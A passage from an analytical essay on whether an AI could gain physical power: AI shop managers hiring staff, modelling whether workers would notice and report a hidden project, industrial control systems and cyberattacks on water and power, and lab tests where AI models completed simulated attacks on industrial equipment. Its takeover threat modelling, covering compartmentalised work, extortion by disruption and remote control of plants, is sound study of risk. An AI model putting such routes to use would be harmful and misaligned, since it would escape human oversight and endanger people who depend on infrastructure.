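The site was still operating three months later. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings on 31 May. All but one were on RentAHuman, and two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. Requesters had cancelled 531 of the listings. YeckehZaare recorded what requesters asked for, so his figures don't show how many people did the work or were paid. RentAHuman says on the website of its investor Y Combinator that it now uses the marketplace for live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat,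 but it doesn't say there how many jobs have been completed.

### Paying and employing them

An AI with a funded account can easily pay someone, since software has sent payments for decades, but becoming an employer is harder. Andon Labs formally employs everyone Luna hires, guarantees their pay and would answer for it in court. It also helped with permits, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. In Sweden, signing a contract or dealing with the authorities usually requires an electronic ID linked to a person's national identity number. Mona could not get one, according to *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* on the Israeli news site ynet.

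Workers also have to trust that they will be paid. RentAHuman holds the payment and releases it when the task is finished. One of the two researchers who studied its listings tried one himself. He followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application and he was not paid. One attempt is weak evidence about the whole site, but an AI would need a reputation for paying reliably if people were to keep working for it.

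### Instructions that the staff had to correct

In its first week of ordering for the café, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs and of the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona ordered for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

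Mona also missed the bakery's order deadline several times, so the staff bought pastries at a supermarket. One worker told the Swedish press that it would have been very hard for Mona to manage without someone there to fix things. In the first months the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000. Andon Labs then replaced the model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered less.

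The AI had trouble because it didn't know what the kitchen was like, most of which a person would have learned by standing in it for five minutes. Better models and a few cameras may well solve this. Until they do, the employees supply common sense as well as physical labor. This makes people more useful than robots as actuators, because they can turn a bad instruction into a sensible action. But a barista who followed orders to the letter would have put the eggs in the oven, so an AI also depends on its employees' goodwill.

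### Checking the work and dealing with failure

An AI manager usually has to judge physical work from whatever the worker sends. YeckehZaare looked at how requesters on RentAHuman handle this. After removing advertisements and other listings that didn't describe a task, he had 779 left, and about half of them required physical action. Requesters asked for photos, the most common visual proof, in 37% of the listings and for video in 27%. A photo is good evidence that a poster is on a wall, but poor evidence that a bolt is tight or that a floor is clean under the furniture. Some tasks also require hiring a second person to inspect the work.

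Luna had the information it needed about one employee, who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for months it responded only with repeated warnings and extra training, Free Press Journal reports. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

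According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter that cites an exclusive report in TIME, Luna, an AI store manager, first proposed a formal warning for a worker and recommended dismissal only after a human manager made clear he wanted it. If that is right, the decision was largely human, and headlines such as Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) overstate how independently Luna acted.

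By July, Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, but did no better. When another employee warned of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna recorded "no issue". Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the first employee much sooner. He considers it a persistent weakness of AI agents that they fail to act without a prompt.

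Workers can currently get away with a lot under an AI manager, apparently because of the same fault that let Anthropic's staff obtain cheap tungsten cubes. AI companies train their models to be agreeable to whoever is talking to them, but a manager sometimes has to disappoint people. Companies could train a model differently for this job, so the weakness may not last.

According to the newsletter, Andon Market's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months. The shop has made sales but no profit. Many human shopkeepers also lose money at first, but the AI has help that they usually lack, because a laboratory is available to remind it of its own rules.

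### Software that already manages workers

Much simpler programs have managed people on a far larger scale for years. Uber's software offers each trip to a driver, sets the fare, gives directions and collects a rating from the passenger, and drivers whose ratings fall too low can lose access to the app. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld scanners show workers which item to fetch next and record how fast they work. Amazon's system could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, according to documents The Verge published in 2019, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. The company had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year.

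These programs avoid most of Luna's problems because companies have narrowed the work to suit them. A trip has a start, an end and a route that a phone can track, so it is easy to check, and the driver already knows how to drive. Engineers have made the surroundings simple enough for a machine with very little understanding, as the wires under the floor did for Moravec's factory vehicles. The method works much less well for repairing an old house, where nobody knows the next step until the wall is open.

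The programs also enforce rules that managers chose, and they rely on the company's contracts and lawyers. But people sometimes do little to oversee individual decisions. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers for suspected fraud. A 2024 EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account.

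Managers have also started to consult chatbots about major personnel decisions affecting salaried employees, as Gilman reported in *Your manager might be asking AI* (2025). If companies replaced the fixed programs that now direct workers with more capable models, an AI could therefore come to direct a great many people without hiring any of them.

### Can instructions carry physical skill?

Luna's shop assistants already knew how to stack shelves, and Uber's drivers already knew how to drive. Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge suggests that an AI couldn't get skilled work from just anyone by talking them through the job, at least not quickly, because skilled people never put much of what they know into words.

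Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete a set of biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time. The researchers trained everyone in safety and in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

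Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success anywhere from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. People who had the models did get further through the intermediate steps.

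Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. This fits Polanyi's point, since a video at least shows a beginner what to do with their hands.

The result is limited evidence about AI managers. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might be better teachers. The novices were also in charge and had to work out what to ask. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might teach them more, though it still couldn't feel what their fingers were doing.

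Instructions work well when they call on a skill the worker already has. "Sand the edges until they're smooth" is enough for a carpenter but nearly useless to someone who has never held sandpaper. RT-2 had the same limitation, since it learned no new movements from web data.

An AI could instead hire someone who can already do the job. Luna arranged for the security company ADT to install an alarm system and didn't need to explain any wiring, because the installers already knew how to do it. Hong and colleagues did not test experienced technicians, but few people would expect 95% of them to fail at routine work in their own field. For an AI with money, getting physical skill is therefore mostly a matter of price. But skilled people are scarcer than willing novices, many need a licence they could lose, and they are much more likely to realize what they are helping to build.

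### Whether the workers would notice

Suppose an AI, or a person using one, is running a project that its workers would want to stop. If each of n workers independently reports it with probability p, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n

When p is 1%, a hundred workers all stay silent in 37% of projects, and a thousand workers all stay silent in about one project in 23,000. The chance that everyone stays silent depends heavily on p, as the table shows.

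| Chance that each worker reports | 100 workers all silent | 1,000 workers all silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Workers can report only what they notice, so p falls if each sees just a small and ordinary part of the project. Someone who only delivers a box, for example, has no reason to call the police. On RentAHuman, workers see a description of the task but not its purpose, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that they can't reliably tell whether a person or a program is employing them. The site's data listed the requester as "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all those that came through software channels.

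The Manhattan Project is the standard example of keeping a project secret by dividing the work. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But it had wartime censorship, armed guards and a government behind it. The Soviet Union learned about it anyway, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whose job required him to understand the work.

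Keeping people ignorant also makes their work worse. The baristas could correct Mona's orders only because they knew they were running a café. A worker who doesn't know what a part is for can't point out that it won't fit, so the AI has to get every detail right in advance, which Luna and Mona did poorly. Somebody usually has to put the pieces together too, and that person sees more than the other workers do.

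A lawful purpose matters more than how the work is divided. If a company openly builds a data centre or a robot factory, a thousand workers may know exactly what they are building and have nothing to report. An AI that gained power this way wouldn't need the workers to keep quiet. The example therefore applies to plots, not to an AI whose projects are legal and well paid.

The assumption that workers act independently is also doubtful. Suppose that half of all such projects look odd enough that each worker has a 2% chance of reporting them, and the other half look so normal that nobody does. The average chance is still 1%, but a hundred workers now all stay silent 57% of the time instead of 37%. But workers who talk to one another may piece together a purpose that none of them would have guessed alone. A single report may also fail to stop the project, since the police may ignore a vague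 tip.

Identity and payment checks don't depend on workers understanding the project or becoming suspicious. Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and employers have to register for tax. An AI can't pass these checks as itself, so whoever holds the account for it has to answer for what happens. Investigators then have someone to question and a record of who was paid. A bank can also freeze the account, which stops everyone's wages at once.

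Freelance marketplaces currently direct most of their checks at workers rather than at the requesters who post jobs. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of the listings asked workers to prove their identity, while nobody had verified the labels on requesters, which came from the requesters themselves or from the platform. Marketplaces could require the same proof from requesters. This would make an anonymous AI employer much easier to trace but do little about an AI working for a registered company, since the company would pass the check.

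## How much physical infrastructure can already be operated by computer?

Computers already operate many valves, pumps and circuit breakers. An AI that could control this equipment would not have to recruit, pay or supervise people to operate it. How much physical power an AI could gain this way depends on who can send the commands, what each machine can do, and how quickly people can take over by hand.

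### A pump and its controller

An *industrial control system* consists of the computers, sensors and actuators that run a plant, grid or pipeline. A pump that fills a town's water tank is a simple example:

1. A sensor measures the depth of the water and sends the reading as an electrical signal.
2. A *programmable logic controller*, a small rugged computer at the site, compares the reading with limits in its program. It might start the pump when the depth falls to 3 metres and stop it at 5 metres.
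3. To start the pump, the controller closes an electrical switch that feeds power to the motor.
4. The water rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the controller repeats the comparison, usually many times a second.

This loop works without the internet or a person watching it. Most utilities add a supervisory system, called SCADA, which collects readings from many sites and shows them on screens in a control room. An operator there can change the limits or start a pump several kilometres away. Electricity grids work similarly, but their sensors measure voltage and current, and the actuator is often a *circuit breaker*, a switch that can interrupt a very large current.

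Suppose such a loop fails and the pump stops when the water is 3 metres deep, in a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres. The tank would then hold 300,000 litres, which would last about seven hours if the town used 12 litres a second. A short failure would do little harm, provided somebody could get to the pump in time.

### Four properties that people run together

People often call a machine "computer-controlled" or "connected" and assume that someone far away could use it for their own purposes. This assumption combines four separate properties:

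- A machine is *computer-actuated* if a signal from a computer makes it move. The town's pump is, but a kitchen tap isn't.
- It is *connected* if it exchanges data with other computers. A depth sensor may report over the phone network, but nobody can move anything through it.
- It is *remotely commandable* if someone elsewhere can change what it does. Many pumps have a switch beside them marked "hand", "off" and "automatic". When it is set to "off", the control room can't start the pump.
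- It can *produce a useful effect* if its movement achieves something that the person or program in command wants. The pump can only move water from one well to one tank, however cleverly anyone controls it.

A machine can have some of these properties without the others. A lift in an old office building is computer-actuated but may not be connected to anything outside the building. The same controller can also matter much more at one site than at another. After a wave of attacks on American water utilities in July 2026, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported that the damage depended partly on whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it.

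### What anyone has counted

Nobody appears to have published a worldwide total of the machines that computers can operate, let alone of those that someone could usefully control remotely. The existing figures can't be added together because they count different things.

Industrial robots are the best-counted part of this infrastructure. Factories had a record 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). China has about 2 million, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan, based on figures in IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). IFR collects data from nearly all suppliers but only estimates how many robots are still in use. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 while the estimated stock grew by only about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 must have dropped out of the estimate.

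The federation counts only reprogrammable, multipurpose machines that can move along at least three axes, which are mostly robot arms. Its count leaves out conveyor belts, presses, ovens and most of the other computer-run equipment in a factory. The count also includes many machines like the spray-painting robot that Brooks described. Someone who took control of such a robot could change how it moves, but would still need people or other machines to bring it parts and paint.

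The largest count for electricity covers smart meters. US utilities had about 119 million in 2022, or 72% of all their meters, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Many models let the utility disconnect a home remotely, but they have no other physical function. The count excludes substation breakers, which matter far more.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, ranging from big-city networks to a single well, and around 3 million miles of natural gas pipeline, but these figures don't show how many pumps and valves an operator can command from a control room. Long pipelines depend heavily on remote control because their valves and pumping stations can be hundreds of kilometres apart.

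Computers run heating, lifts, door locks and refrigeration in buildings. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions, without giving details, a recent French case in which hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires.

Car makers can change the behaviour of large fleets at once. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States and fixed them with a remote software update. An update can alter how a car brakes or steers, but it doesn't enable an ordinary car to deliver a parcel by itself.

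The US aviation regulator had just under 800,000 drone registrations in late 2024. A hobbyist can register once and fly several drones, so the real number of drones is higher. Ukraine's government said the country's manufacturers made more than 2 million drones in 2024, but most of these needed a pilot, and many were built to be destroyed on their first mission. Automated laboratories are even harder to count because the term has no agreed definition. It can mean one robot that moves liquids on a bench or a building full of linked instruments.

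Counts of control devices on the public internet are more common. Companies that survey the internet record which addresses respond like industrial equipment, and one of them, Censys, found about 145,000 such services worldwide in 2024. These counts help warn owners, but they are a poor measure of how much infrastructure a computer could operate. They miss everything on private networks, including most of a well-run power station. They may also include decoys that security researchers set up and devices that only take readings, and may count several services on the same machine separately.

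Counts of attacks are narrower still. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports a one-month count from the US government's cybersecurity agency, which leaves out systems that attackers could have reached but did not target.

### Centrifuges, substations and a dam

Software has destroyed industrial equipment at least once. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Inspectors' counts suggest that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Even so, the plant enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009, because technicians could install new machines.

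The attacks on Ukraine's grid interrupted service but destroyed little. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at about thirty substations of three regional companies, and some 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies' control centres were still not fully working two months later, so staff had to do more of the routine switching manually. In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour, until staff restored it manually.

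Access to infrastructure controls doesn't always have much effect. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway. About 500 litres of extra water flowed out every second for four hours before anyone stopped it, but nobody was hurt. In December 2025, attackers cut off communications between grid companies and more than thirty Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

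### Water and power in 2026

American officials had some warning of the July 2026 attacks. In April, EPA (2026) and other federal agencies announced that Iranian-affiliated attackers were disrupting control equipment at water and wastewater systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that the July attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days, and that Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine more.

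The attack shut down the well and the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. According to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*, the city announced the outage at 9:34 a.m. and reported just under two hours later that public works crews had the plant running again. The attack caused no physical damage. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls or communications but kept the water flowing by hand.

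Other utilities fared worse. The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some authorities told residents to boil their water. The two agencies did not blame any country or group, but press reports have pointed to Iran.

A small British power plant was also out of service for four days that July. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes an energy minister confirming an incident at a "small-scale energy generator". The length of the outage and the suspected link to Iran come from The Telegraph's unnamed sources. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

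Outages at small sites lasted from two hours in Braham to four days at the British plant, and the published accounts don't explain the difference. Still, people ended these outages by going to the equipment and working on it. The record is incomplete because companies often prefer not to publicize an attack.

### AI models in simulated plants

Nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on American water utilities or the British plant to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). In the closest real case, someone using commercial AI, mostly Claude, broke into several Mexican government organizations. The AI identified a possible route to a water utility's controls, but the industrial security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

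The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on a simulation called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had not completed the simulation in testing. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't complete the simulation either.

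Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks were also small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so AISI draws no conclusion about how the models would do against real systems with people defending them.

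The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in a Virginia laboratory that imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight goals the firm had set, and in the last test they moved the arm. They had to wait for a person's approval before doing anything physical. Help Net Security also reports that one controller initially rejected a stop command and that a setting on the equipment once prevented a motor from starting remotely, though the models often found another way to proceed.

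Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when companies worry about attacks, but the result fits the trend in AISI's tests. The result shows that current models can make unfamiliar industrial equipment move, but not that they could run a factory, because the laboratory had no orders to fill and nothing to produce.

A third set of tests covered only planning. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. But Yeni Safak reports that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos also gave them the information they needed about each site, which a real attacker would have to find.

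### What limits control from a distance

The simplest limit is that people can often operate the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine and Minnesota. This depends on having enough people who know how. A crew can close the breakers at one substation in minutes, but a utility with thirty affected substations and only five crews has to send each crew to several sites in turn. Companies that cut staff because automation works well also lose some of their ability to operate without it. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation for this reason.

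Many plants also have safety devices that work independently of the main controller. In the water tank example, a float could cut power to the pump whenever the water rose above 5.5 metres, even if someone had changed the controller's program. A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to push back its spring, and no message sent to the controller can keep it closed.

This protection is much weaker if the alarm and the emergency shutdown run on the same computer as everything else. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a federal advisory about related attacks that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, creating unsafe conditions without alerting the operators. Attackers can also get into separate safety computers, as they did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. That computer shut the plant down when something went wrong, which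 was expensive for the owner but is what engineers want a safety system to do when it fails.

Some plants keep their control networks separate from the internet. Stuxnet still got into Natanz, which was isolated in this way, but isolation makes continuing control much harder. An AI outside the plant couldn't see the effects of its commands or correct mistakes. It would have to rely on software inside the plant that works without further instructions, which may be enough to break centrifuges but is a bad way to run them.

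Sites also differ widely. Two towns may buy the same controller, but a signal that opens a valve in one might start a fan in the other, and the controller's program may not show what equipment it controls. These differences protect infrastructure less than they used to, because a capable AI can study a new site much faster than a person can. Some sites are also more alike than they look. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar networks because outside contractors had set them up.

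Finally, equipment wears out. Even an AI with perfect control of a pump would need a maintenance crew when its bearings failed.

### Breaking a plant and running it

All of the attacks described here interrupted a service, damaged equipment or, in Norway, released some water. None of the attackers kept a plant running for their own purposes for months. This is partly because most of them evidently wanted disruption, so it doesn't prove that long-term control is impossible. But there are good reasons to think long-term control is much harder than disruption.

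Someone can stop a water plant by stopping one essential part of it. To keep it supplying clean water, they need power, treatment chemicals, working pumps and regular tests, and they must respond when a pipe bursts. They also need the staff to cooperate or not to notice. Staff can usually disconnect a plant from the network, and they have good reason to do so once the water stops.

Disruption can still give an attacker some power, because people will pay to end it. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They had not taken over the pumps, but the company shut the pipeline down for about six days as a precaution. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. An AI could use money like that to hire people, who can do many kinds of physical work that computer-controlled infrastructure can't.

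Extortion is a poor basis for lasting power, since each attack gives owners a reason to remove the access that made it possible. Disrupting the grid would also be risky for an AI, because its own computers need electricity. Backup generators can keep a data centre running for a while, but someone has to deliver their fuel.

### Control that operators grant

An AI that operators have put in charge of equipment is in a much better position than an intruder. It doesn't have to hide, and the staff will repair the machines it uses and tell it when a reading looks wrong.

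In 2018, Google gave an AI system control of the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose settings that would save energy within safety limits that Google's operators had set. The ordinary control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and the operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

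The system controlled real machinery productively and needed no robot or hired worker to adjust a fan. It used a much simpler kind of AI than today's models. For decades, even simpler software has adjusted the output of power stations on electricity grids every few seconds to match supply to demand. People are evidently willing to let computers run important equipment if the task is narrow and the results are easy to measure.

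Operators may now give more general models a larger role. The US Energy Department has built a testbed where utilities and grid operators can check whether an AI model is easy to manipulate or leaks sensitive information. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that the testbed is also meant to help them decide how to integrate AI into critical systems. Testing is a sensible precaution, but operators will still have to decide how much control a model should have once it passes.

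Whoever gives an AI control of a system also decides how far that control extends. Google's system could adjust the cooling but couldn't order a new chiller or send electricity to another building. An AI given control of many such systems would have considerable power over the physical world, but it would still need something to connect them. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University let a system based on GPT-4 design chemical reactions and run them on automated laboratory equipment, but the researchers had to move the plates of chemicals between machines by hand.

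## Does the critique of central planning apply to strategy on a large scale?

Whoever controls many pumps, factories and workers still has to decide what to do with them. Brooks and his allies argued that a robot can't cross a busy room by building a complete model of it and computing every step in advance. A society is far more complicated than a room, and it changes while anyone tries to model it, so perhaps no mind, however intelligent, could steer one by planning. If so, an AI would be bad at strategy for the same reason that Shakey was bad at noticing moved blocks, and better robotic hands wouldn't help.

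Almost certainly, nobody can work out in advance every step towards a distant goal in a large society, and that applies to ministers and generals as much as to machines. This extension of Brooks's argument also concludes that nobody can pursue such a goal successfully, which doesn't follow. People have built railway networks, won wars and run companies for decades without ever having a complete plan. To judge what the critique means for an AI, it is useful to know how plans helped those people and what they did when the plans failed.

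### The photocopier that could not see its users

The best-known account of how people use plans is *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She turned the work into a book in 1987, and in the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she explains how it began. Xerox had launched a large photocopier with an advertisement in which a figure in a white lab coat assured customers that they only had to press the green button. Customers complained that the machine was too complicated. Suchman had one installed at the research centre and filmed her colleagues trying to use it, and found that even these scientists and engineers struggled.

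Other researchers at the centre then built a computerized "expert help system" for the copier. It treated the user's task as a plan and gave instructions one step at a time. Suchman studied people using it. A person in the room could have seen the users puzzling over a diagram and heard them disagree about what it meant, but the machine could detect only actions that changed its state, such as pressing a button. If users made a mistake that the machine registered as the expected action, it went on to the next instruction and left them more confused.

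Suchman concluded that instructions can never be complete, because whoever follows them has to work out what they mean in the situation at hand. She compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because travellers can see it for themselves.

Suchman's most disputed example was a canoeist about to go down some rapids. The canoeist may study the water and plan a route, but once the canoe is moving, she wrote, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. *Lessons from Lucy Suchman* quotes her as saying that the plan's purpose is to orient the canoeist beforehand rather than to get the canoe through. So she saw a plan as a resource that people use while acting, not as something that controls them the way a program controls a computer.

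Suchman (1983) had already applied this idea to organizations by studying how office staff audited bills that their company had to pay. The office had an official procedure, but part of the staff's job was to work out what it required in a particular case. This is only one office, but it's a reason to think that the gap between a plan and what people do also exists in larger organizations.

### A plan that says what to do next

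Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon thought that Suchman had underrated planning. Simon had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, so he was defending his life's work. He and Vera called her canoe claim "extremely counterintuitive" to experienced canoeists. They said that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids.

In their account, a good plan for the rapids is a rough path along the main currents, together with ways of getting back to it. If there is a rock straight ahead, the canoeist avoids it first and then returns to the path. The plan's most important benefit is that fewer emergencies happen. Most human plans, they argued, are *strategies*, meaning rules for choosing each action based on the latest information. Even a chess master who looks many moves ahead commits only to the next one, then thinks again after the opponent replies.

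They illustrated the difference with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. There are three pegs, the player may move only one disk at a time, and a larger disk must never sit on a smaller one. Vera and Simon describe two programs that solve it:

- The first keeps a list of goals in memory and works through them without looking at the pegs. If someone secretly moves a disk, the program is "in deep and incurable trouble".
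- The second looks for the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg. If it can't move that disk, it looks for the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one. It keeps no list of goals, so it can carry on after any interruption.

Both programs manipulate symbols, so Vera and Simon could claim that a symbolic system can respond to its surroundings from moment to moment, which the situated roboticists had said such systems couldn't do. They also report that beginners at the puzzle often look for the next available move, as the second program does, but tend to plan the movement of whole stacks as they improve. People evidently don't always plan less as they become more skilled, at least when nothing moves unless they move it.

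Relying on what is visible also leads to mistakes. Vera and Simon cite Jill Larkin, who recorded 100 mistakes people made while brewing coffee. Seventy happened because something important was out of sight, such as whether the pot was already full. Almost everything that matters to the head of a large organization is out of sight, so a strategist who reacted only to the immediate surroundings would do very badly.

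### What the replies left standing

The journal that published Vera and Simon's article also printed replies. Philip Agre (1993), in *The Symbolic Worldview*, treated the symbolic approach as a way of seeing the world rather than a theory that an experiment might refute. William Clancey (1993) objected that if Brooks's robots count as symbol systems, then so do vending machines, cats and people, and the term no longer explains much. He accepted that a symbolic model can describe what people do, but denied that the brain works the same way. He also said that research on situated action didn't reject planning.

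Suchman (1993) also replied, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, but Suchman (1995) still complained that people took her to mean that "generalization of any kind is impossible", a claim she agreed would refute itself. She accepted that general plans exist and have consequences, and wanted to know how people produce them and make them work in particular cases.

Clancey has a point about the word "symbol", but whether canoeists have symbols in their heads makes little difference to an AI's power. It matters more whether a system built out of symbols can revise its plans as events unfold, and Vera and Simon were right that it can. Suchman was right that even a flexible plan leaves a lot for somebody to work out on the spot. An AI that plans for thousands of people would have to leave that work to them or find some way of doing it from a distance.

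### The steamer that is about to leave half empty

The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that the facts a central planner would need never exist in one place. Each person knows a little about their own circumstances. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to leave half empty. Such facts would be out of date by the time they reached the planner, and many would never appear in any statistics. Prices let people act on these facts anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

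Hayek and Brooks both wanted whatever is closest to events to respond without reporting to the centre and waiting for orders. But Hayek thought the real dispute was over who should plan, not whether to plan, and he wanted many people to do it separately. The firms in his economy have goals, records and forecasts, which Brooks left out of his robot Allen. They also have competing interests, unlike the layers of Allen, which all belonged to a single machine.

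In 1967, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to critics of central planning that a computer could solve the equations for an entire economy in less than a second. This misses Hayek's main point, because a faster computer doesn't help with facts that nobody has recorded. Hayek's objection has weakened since then, because shops, banks and phones record a great deal that once existed only in people's heads. But it still applies to facts that don't exist until somebody has to make a choice. For example, a manufacturer may not know how much tin it can do without until the price doubles.

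Hayek's argument applies to an AI that tries to replace markets, but hardly to one that uses them. An AI that wanted tin could buy it at the market price without knowing anything about mines. Large companies already combine planning with buying on markets. Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that managers inside a company direct people by instruction because negotiating a price for every task would cost too much. So planning on a large scale is common where the planner can buy what it doesn't know how to make.

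### Forests in straight rows

James Scott, a political scientist at Yale, collected examples of failed planning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In one, foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, because the rows were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew very well, but the next did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. The damage took about a century to become obvious because trees grow so slowly.

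Scott blamed such failures on contempt for local know-how, which is close to what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. One of his best pieces of evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees stop production by following the regulations exactly. If the official rules were enough to run a factory, this would do no harm. Suchman similarly found that official procedures were not enough to run the accounts office.

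Scott's planners, unlike Brooks's robots, could change the world to fit their model. Shakey's researchers did this on a small scale when they painted the faces of its blocks, and governments have done it to whole populations. In the 1970s Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, where officials could count them and provide services. Scott thinks this seriously harmed farming because the officials ignored what farmers knew about their own land.

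Scott's examples are better evidence about human welfare than about power. He argued that a government can tax, conscript and police people more easily once it has arranged them in a form it can record. A plan can therefore make life worse for almost everyone it affects and still strengthen whoever imposed it. An AI that only wanted control might not care if the second crop of trees failed, as long as it didn't depend on the wood.

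Scott also chose his cases because they went wrong. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox was centrally organized and covered dozens of countries, and it succeeded. The original strategy in 1967 relied on mass vaccination. Health workers in Nigeria who were short of vaccine found that they could stop an outbreak by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them, and the campaign adopted this method widely. The organizers kept the same goal throughout but were willing to change how they pursued it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

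### Orders that give a reason

Armies have long tried to combine a central goal with local decisions. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff for thirty years, warned against relying on any plan of operations past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The German army developed what English-speaking armies call *mission command*, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, then lets them decide how.

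For example, a lieutenant might have orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross the river before Friday. If the lieutenant finds the bridge destroyed and enemy engineers building another one upstream, guarding the ruins makes no sense. A lieutenant who knows the purpose of the order can move upstream without asking permission.

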